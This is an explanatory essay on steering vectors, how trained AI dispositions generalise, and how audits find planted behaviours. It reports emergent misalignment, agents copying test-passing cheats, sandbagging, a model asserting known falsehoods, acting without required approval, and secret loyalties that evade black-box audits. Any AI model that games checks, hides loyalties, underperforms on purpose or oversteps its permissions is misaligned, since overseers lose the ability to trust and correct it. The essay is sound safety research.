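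Steering at a strength low enough to keep the output fluent could still change the model's behavior in other ways. For comparison, Anthropic steered with vectors unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Some of these also changed how often the model misbehaved, by up to about as much as the clearest effect of the testing-related vectors. Anthropic also found that one of the testing-related vectors may make the model friendlier and more conversational. Researchers have seen the same kinds of side effect in small models.

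### What a study of a leading model would need

We can't tell from small models how large these losses and side effects would be in a leading one. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep behaviors apart, so steering might disturb less. But leading models also reason at length and work through long tasks, so small errors have more chance to build up. The few comparisons between model sizes are mixed. Feature steering lowered accuracy by 14 points in the larger Llama model and by 20 in the smaller one. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, side effects appeared in 49% of possible pairs in the larger Gemma model and 33% in the smaller, although the two models also tolerated different ranges of steering strength.

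To settle the point for obedience, researchers would have to steer a leading model toward following orders from an identified authority, freeze the settings as Raj did, and increase the strength until obedience changed by much more than 12 points. They would then measure what else changed, on both short questions and tasks that take hours. If steering changes the result on 5% of questions, they would need about 7,700 questions to measure the overall change in accuracy to within half a point, far more than Raj's 64 mathematics problems. They would also need to test a broad range of behaviors, as Ong and colleagues did, use SteerCheck's comparison directions, and include orders from impostors.

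The same study should also test prompting and fine-tuning, each adjusted to increase obedience as much as steering does. Steering would look promising if it kept the loss of ability under one point and caused fewer side effects than the alternatives. If the loss grew with steering strength, as it did in small models, developers using steering would have to choose between ability and obedience.

Outside researchers can't steer a model without access to its activations, so for closed models the developer would have to run the experiment or give others access. Anthropic's experiments show that a developer can steer a leading model and compare the results with those from irrelevant vectors. The developer would still have to publish the effects on a full set of capability tests at several steering strengths. Independent researchers could run the same experiment on the largest open-weight models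 if they could afford the computing power.

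## Whether a disposition holds in new situations

Even if a developer could steer a model toward obedience without making it less capable, the obedience would still have to hold when orders came in a different form, the task changed, other AI systems were involved, or someone put the model under pressure. Dispositions set through training must also hold in these situations. Most of the evidence on steering comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, while some of the evidence on training comes from leading models.

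### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic study of how much a steering vector's effect varies from one input to another. Earlier researchers had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues used Panickssery's averaging method on Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-weight Qwen 1.5 model. They steered 40 behaviors, ranging from personality traits to flattery and corrigibility, and measured the model's preference on each question as

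m = (score of the matching answer) − (score of the opposing answer)

The model converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The researchers calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Steering works as intended if the line slopes upward. If it slopes downward, the input is "anti-steerable", meaning that steering toward a behavior makes the model less likely to choose it.

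Suppose m starts at 0.5 on two questions, so the model gives the matching answer a probability of 62% on each. Steering raises m to 2 on one question and lowers it to 0 on the other, which changes the probabilities to 88% and 50%. The average rises from 62% to 69%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would record a success, even though steering made the matching answer less likely on one of the two questions.

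For several behaviors, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. This was partly due to trivial differences in answer format. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was option A, others when it was option B, and "Yes" was generally easier to steer toward than "No". These biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the options in the examples. Even the vector for corrigibility, one of the easier behaviors to steer, worked better when the matching answer was B. Real orders don't have lettered options, but other irrelevant details might affect steering, and we can't tell which ones.

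### Why some vectors fail

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. Braun steered Llama 2 7B on 36 behaviors, using 250 pairs of examples to compute each vector and 500 new questions to test it. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors. The test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so these failures occurred without any change in situation.

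Braun found that vectors worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity to the finished vector. A toy case with two pairs shows why direction could matter more than size:

| Differences from two pairs | Steering vector | Average length of the differences | Average cosine similarity to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
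| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| (2, 0) and (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |

If the differences for two pairs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vector is their average, (3, 0), which summarizes both well. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they mostly cancel out, and their average, (1, 0), is short and resembles neither. If the differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), the vector points in the right direction for both pairs but pushes too hard for the first and too weakly for the second.

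Braun's data are consistent with this explanation. The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion whether a behavior was easy or hard to steer, so inconsistent length was not the main cause of failure. The typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the behaviors that steered best and more than four times as long for those that steered worst, which indicates that much of the signal had canceled out in the latter.

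Another predictor was how well the vector's direction separated the two kinds of answer. Braun measured each activation's position along that direction and calculated

d′ = |mean of the matching answers − mean of the opposing answers| / √(average of the two variances)

If the groups' means are 4 and 2 and both variances are 1, d′ is 2 and they overlap fairly little. If both variances are 16, d′ is 0.5 and the groups are hard to tell apart. Behaviors with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

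A developer could calculate both measures before using a vector and discard unpromising vectors. The measures predict which behaviors will be hard to steer, but not which individual inputs steering will fail on. The evidence for them comes from one small model.

Better training prompts may not make steering more reliable. Braun tried seven ways of writing them, some with added instructions or demonstrations. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions but worked about equally well on average, and they tended to struggle with the same behaviors. The wording had a much larger effect on which particular questions went wrong. Adding instructions also made the differences agree more closely without making steering clearly more reliable. Close agreement may therefore indicate that a behavior is easy to steer, but increasing the agreement may not make the behavior easier to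 steer.

Braun concludes that models represent some behaviors in ways too complicated for one direction to capture. If obedience is one of them, collecting more examples wouldn't produce a dependable vector. A more flexible steering method might still work.

### A different prompt or a different model

Tan and colleagues also tested steering vectors under prompts that differed from the ones used to compute them. They computed some vectors under a neutral prompt and tested them when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They computed others under a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and tested them when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

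Behaviors that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effect was smaller on average under the new prompt, and vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This tendency was weak, but it is inconvenient because developers mostly want steering for situations where the model would otherwise behave differently. A change of subject can also weaken the effect, as it did for most of Raj's flattery vectors.

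The same behaviors were generally easy or hard to steer in both of Tan and colleagues' models, although the two models had different designs. But in *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) give reason for caution about applying results from one model to others. They tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

One method, function vectors, compresses examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector. Adding the vector should make the model do the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy after reading five examples. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. An extensive search for better settings raised this to 52%.

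Another method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier one. Its inventors had reported results only for the original Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that it helped one of these, but found little or no benefit in most other models. On one measure of truthfulness, it reduced the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

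These experiments tested facts and language skills, and their three methods did not include the one Tan and colleagues used. Both findings could therefore be right. The same behaviors may be hard to steer across models, even if a given method works on some models and not others. Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the models' design that explained the differences. A developer who replaced an AI enforcer with a newer model would have to retest the steering from scratch.

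### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can have the opposite problem, in which a change spreads far beyond the examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment to warn the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

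It also began to give malicious answers about other things, including claims that AI should enslave humans and violent advice in response to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of eight questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions for the experiment, so the percentages don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary conversation.

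When the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching, the broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. Training on secure code didn't produce the misalignment either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the examples, which seems malicious when an assistant secretly gives users dangerous code they didn't ask for.

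Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. The models trained on insecure code did become broadly malicious, but they usually still refused such requests. A developer could therefore produce either trait without the other, and a ruler who tested only for refusals would miss the malicious model.

The misalignment also depended on the prompt. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed normal before. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences, often containing numbers such as 666, from a model they had told to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same format as those sequences. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the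 user's message.

Other teams have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that hadn't had the usual assistant training, so assistant training can't be the only cause. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't seem to be a simple fix.

### Honesty under a system prompt

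Ordinary training can also produce dispositions that depend heavily on circumstances. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a test named MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). The test establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or system prompt presses it to.

Mythos 5.1 stayed consistent with its beliefs on about 85% of 904 prompts, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5. The margin of error on the 85% is about 2.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic attributed the drop to system prompts that pushed the model toward false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its predecessors to assert these claims, even though its written reasoning showed that it recognized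 them as false. It complied partly because of the instruction and partly because it judged that the answer would do little harm.

This could be closer to role-play than to serious deception, and the model might have refused to lie if lying would have endangered someone. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. A single score would not show that its honesty had improved in some situations and declined in others.

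A ruler might welcome a model that asserts whatever its system prompt requires. But that model would also help an intruder who changed the prompt, and the ruler would have less reason to believe its reports.

### The influence of other agents

An agent's behavior can also depend on what it sees other agents doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task.

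In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights had not changed, and the instructions still forbade cheating.

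Part of the effect came from how Vaid described the grading. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence didn't give agents permission to break the rule, but 30 of 68 lone agents who read it cheated.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because the label looks like permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found some support for both. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

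The effect didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This suggests that most of the change depended on the conversation and that clearing it would remove much of the problem. An enforcer on a long assignment might not be able to clear its conversation, because it would need to remember what had happened.

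Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater in every network. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing in the record was labeled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

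Copies of a model may fail together because they share a flaw, and Vaid's results suggest they may also fail together by copying one another. An honest agent's warning in the team chat could reduce the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This shows that the behavior isn't inevitable, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so a model that cheats in them might still follow military orders reliably. But testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

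### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also go beyond its instructions while trying to carry them out. In simulated scenarios, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to act without required human approval, but slightly less inclined to probe the limits of its permissions for no reason. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks rather than seeking more control in general. In some conversations flagged by Anthropic's monitoring, an early version of the model took a consequential action the user hadn't asked for, while its activations seemed to represent the user as having approved it.

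Such overreach would be a serious problem in a coercive role. Commanders often give broad orders and expect subordinates to know what those orders don't cover. An AI enforcer that took an order to secure a building as permission to switch off its own supervision would be dangerous even if it never refused an order. If it also denied doing so, a commander who relied on its report wouldn't know that the supervision had stopped.

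### A test that would settle the point

None of these experiments followed one disposition for weeks while the model's circumstances changed. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its automated audit, which has limited coverage of very long tasks. When a scenario involves several agents, the investigating model plays the others, and may not do so realistically.

To test obedience, researchers could prepare four versions of a leading model: one with no added intervention, one with a system prompt, one with steering and one with fine-tuning. Each intervention would aim to make the model follow lawful orders from one identified authority and refuse the same orders from anyone else. They would then freeze every setting and leave teams of agents working for several weeks.

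During that time they would vary the wording of the prompts, the kind of task, the honesty of the agents' teammates and the pressure on the agents to cut corners. With two options for each, there are 16 combinations. Suppose about 10% of agents fail, and the researchers want to measure the rate to within 3 points. They would need about 384 independent agents for each combination. Teammates influence one another, however, so with teams of 16 and a correlation of 0.1 between any two teammates' failures, the number rises by a factor of

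1 + (16 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.5

That makes 960 agents, or 60 teams, for each combination. All 16 combinations would take 15,360 agents for each version of the model, or about 61,000 across all versions. Vaid used a third as many, on much shorter tasks, so testing every combination would be expensive. The researchers could begin with the combinations that seem most likely to cause failures.

Researchers would need to compare each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same order, because averages don't show which inputs steering pushes in the wrong direction. They should also replace some agents with fresh ones partway through, as Vaid did, to distinguish a change in the model's general behavior from the effect of a long conversation. After removing the pressure, they would keep checking whether the original behavior returned.

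If the failure rate stayed low in every combination until the last week, steering rarely pushed an answer the wrong way, and the agents hadn't recognized the test, that would be good evidence that the disposition holds in those conditions. If failures rose sharply in only one combination, such as strong pressure alongside dishonest teammates, developers would know not to rely on the model there.

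## How often audits find a planted behavior

An auditor may not know which disposition to look for, unlike a researcher testing whether obedience holds in new situations. If a model has a disposition it doesn't admit to, the auditor has to identify the disposition as well as show that it exists. Success rates for this search come mostly from tests on model organisms, which are models in which researchers have planted a disposition, so they can check the auditor's answer.

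### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team prepares a model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to do whatever automated raters tend to reward, even where people would dislike the result, and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four auditing teams discovered this aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

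This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the only team without the weights also lacked the training data. A team with the data but not the weights might also have succeeded.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, which a dangerous model could do to pass a safety test. The auditors received five models. Two of them sandbagged unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could use the password to prove that these models had the missing ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The auditors could therefore miss a model that sandbagged or wrongly flag one that didn't.

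They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really did | Estimate without training access | Estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
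| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right about only one model, Oak. They suspected all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They were right about Oak partly by luck, because they were most suspicious of its answers on a reasoning test where it was doing its best.

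Training access helped the auditors recognize that Cedar was sandbagging, because its scores rose sharply after they trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. They also became less suspicious of two other models, correctly for Maple but incorrectly for Oak, and finished with two right out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have corrected the mistakes about both models. But this kind of training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

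Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The game therefore doesn't establish that the auditors did worse than chance, and one team auditing five models is too small a sample to give a dependable detection rate. It does show that skilled people can spend 240 hours on five models and still misjudge most of them.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, so a developer could do this as a precaution without knowing whether a model was sandbagging. But the answer had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. A developer worried about a hidden loyalty might not know which situation to train on.

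### Results from AuditBench

Auditing games take a lot of people's time, and players can't repeat a game once they know the answer. AuditBench uses a language model as the auditor, which can start each investigation afresh. Each of the 14 behaviors appears in four of the 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used either a milder or a stricter form of training to discourage confessions. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations.

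| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

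The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. In text completion, the audited model continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant, which can bring out material that resembles its training data. With generated prompts, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied openings at once and the auditor reads all the results. When the auditor had to think of its own openings, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many different inputs.

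Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest group had learned the planted behavior from documents and received the milder training against confession, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall figure of 58.0% would be much lower if the benchmark included more of the hardest models.

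### Where white-box tools helped and hurt

On average, adding a white-box tool raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and received the milder training. On models with the stricter training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

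One of the better white-box tools, the activation oracle, beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. A steering vector that pushed the model toward the kind of reply it gives when an auditor prefills a confession also beat chat alone on eight. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, and so did the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they most favor.

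These averages hide some large differences between behaviors. One planted behavior was skepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one model, the auditor found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

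Another planted behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Chatting with the model rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, it wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

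Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that the value of white-box tools depended on the behavior. They audited 163 models whose answers to medical questions were biased by the patient's race, gender or age. Auditors found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three white-box tools they tried helped auditors find racial bias, but steering toward honesty made audits for age bias worse by 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

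This auditor had an easier start than AuditBench's because it began with ten examples of the model's answers in cases involving the bias. Using chat alone, it did best on models that openly mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The rank correlation between its success and these mentions was 0.79, so much of its success may have come from reading what the models wrote.

### Why useful evidence doesn't always lead to a correct answer

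Extra tools often lowered auditors' success rate on AuditBench, even though an auditor can ignore a tool that doesn't help. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between the evidence a tool provides and an auditor's success in using it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the auditor never tried it. When the auditor could prefill the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

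Tools could also distract the auditor. A model steered toward honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor used its limited time investigating them. With Petri's summaries, the auditor found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own.

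In other cases the auditor saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, though such evidence can look obvious only once someone knows the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the auditor read descriptions of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and reported flattery.

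People have similar trouble. In the sandbagging game, deception probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, and relying on them more would have somewhat improved the auditors' predictions. The auditors gave the probes little weight, which was reasonable because the probes had also raised false alarms and were hard to check.

AuditBench's auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as auditors improve, and a better auditor would probably use the tools more sensibly. But better models might also be harder to audit, which AuditBench doesn't test because it holds the audited models fixed.

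### Ten guesses and repeated runs

AuditBench accepts any one right guess out of ten, and only the researchers, who have the answer key, can tell which guess that is.

With chat alone, a run has a 35.5% chance of including a correct guess among its ten. If each successful run contains exactly one, an auditor that picked a guess at random would be right about 3.6% of the time, while one that always ranked the correct guess first would be right 35.5% of the time. For the best tool, the range is 5.8% to 58.0%. A real auditor would probably fall in between, since it would have some idea which guesses had the strongest support.

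All 56 models have a planted behavior, so AuditBench can't measure a false-alarm rate either. The sandbagging game, which included sound models, suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. Some of the guesses that AuditBench counts as wrong may also describe real faults, because AuditBench didn't remove the quirks that the original model already had.

Running an audit several times seems an easy way to improve the odds. If each run on a hard model has a 22% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

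1 − (1 − 0.22)^10 ≈ 92%

But the runs are independent only if each has the same chance regardless of which model the auditor is investigating. If some behaviors are easy to find and others are nearly impossible, repetition helps much less:

| How an average of 22% might arise | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has a 22% chance | 22% | 92% |
| Half the models have a 40% chance and half have 4% | 22% | 66% |
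| The auditor always finds 22% of the behaviors and never finds the rest | 22% | 22% |

AuditBench's failures cluster by behavior. With chat alone, the auditor found the concern for animal welfare in 94% of runs and the tendency to agree with mistaken users in 27%. On the model that was skeptical of regulation, it found the behavior in 1 in 16 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 48% chance of finding it at least once. With a better tool, the auditor found it in 15 in 16 runs. An auditor with a fixed budget would often do better to vary its methods than to repeat one.

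Repeating an audit also produces more wrong guesses. Ten runs can generate 100 guesses, and if only one is correct, somebody has to investigate or dismiss the other 99. Guesses that recur in several runs may deserve more attention, but an auditor can make the same mistake repeatedly, as it did when it mistook enthusiasm for flattery.

### Audits for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is the planted behavior most relevant to coercive roles, because it could help someone seize power. AuditBench includes a mild example, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a more dangerous one. Their models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, favored one politician in certain circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

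The researchers audited the models with five fixed black-box tests, including direct questions and prefilled replies. They collected 30 responses per test for each model at each level of knowledge they gave the auditor, and checked every apparent detection by hand.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate in any test |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
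| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the circumstances | 17% |

Zero detections in 30 responses is compatible with a true detection rate as high as about 10%. The five tests together produced 150 responses per model at each level, which lowers that upper limit to about 2% if the responses were independent. Knowing when the loyalty appeared didn't help unless the auditor also knew whom it served.

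The 17% came from asking one model direct questions, and most of the other tests had lower rates. Five of that model's 30 responses were revealing, so an auditor who already suspected the right politician could have found strong evidence fairly quickly. The original models, without the loyalty, gave no such answers in these tests. For three further versions of the model, though, the highest rate was only one response in 30.

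An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular beneficiary could test every possible one in every possible set of circumstances. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. A large developer could perhaps run 200,000 conversations, but nobody can be sure that the list includes the circumstances that trigger the behavior.

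Even when Petri was given both the beneficiary and the circumstances, its audits were not conclusive. The loyal behavior appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, also appeared loyal in 70% of its conversations. Auditors therefore need to compare a suspect model with one that has no planted loyalty, and to check whether the suspect model treats other politicians the same way. In the five fixed tests, one model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

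Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of the training data that was planted | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 or 3 planted conversations at these levels, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. It didn't need to catch them all, because one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. The auditor also didn't need to know the beneficiary. But the counts are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might make planted data look innocent.

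An auditor can use this method only if the developer provides the complete training data. The three successful teams in the hidden-objective game had it, but a government buying a finished model might not. Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box tools. They think these tools might do better, since simple probes have exposed other models with hidden triggers.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behavior

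A newer method may help auditors who suspect a behavior but don't know when it appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on obvious examples of a suspected behavior while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behavior should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't. They measured this as

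R = (behavior score after training a small share of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

An R near 1 means a small change was enough. The difference disappears if too few weights can change, because no model learns the behavior, or if all of them can, because almost any model does.

Kane and colleagues first tried limited training on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten ordinary attacks, including prefilled replies, could not distinguish these models from sound ones, but limited training separated all five from their sound counterparts. When the researchers compared the flawed models only with one another, the method identified the right behavior in four of the five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original, even though the training examples did not exactly match the planted behaviors and were only related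 to them.

The method also worked on flaws that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched the model extensively and found neither behavior.

An auditor still needs a roughly correct suspicion to write the examples, so the method is better at confirming a hypothesis than at suggesting one. For a secret loyalty, the auditor might have to guess the beneficiary. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic blind audit.

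The seven AuditBench models used here are smaller ones based on Qwen, and were chosen for how clearly each showed its planted behavior before any further training. The method might do less well on models whose behavior is fainter. AuditBench's own success rates come from larger models based on Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all of these showed their behaviors more strongly than the original model. But when an auditor misses a behavior in any test of this kind, part of the reason could be that the behavior wasn't successfully planted.

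### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

There is good evidence that some planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models before and after finetuning. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated pieces of web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference alone often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary", and steering with it made the model write about cakes.

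An AI auditor that received these results and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best auditor with only chat access did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The auditor with the results did well on the details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only auditor.

Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can do better on them by always representing that subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant left little or no trace. A flaw that arises during such training may therefore be much harder to read from the activations than one that researchers plant with a few thousand similar examples.

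One study found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace left by training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this method less dependable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for an activation oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

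Other changes in training had larger effects. When Szablewski and colleagues introduced a quirk during the model's normal training instead of afterward, it was often among the hardest to identify. Quirks were also hard to identify when a model had learned them from another model's answers. An activation oracle identified these quirks 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% when the model had learned them directly. These were very small models with harmless quirks, so the figures may not apply to a leading model with a dangerous flaw. But they suggest that a white-box tool's success rate depends on how researchers planted the flaw, even when the resulting behavior looks the same.

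The best white-box results also generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the flaw. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, but an outside auditor may not have one. If the flaw arose during broad training, the two versions will also differ in many legitimate ways, and the auditor won't know which difference matters.

Unrealistic training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined a set of small models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training taught the models to answer only yes or no, so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one. The researchers retrained 80 of them with less damage to their general abilities. The models whose abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens.

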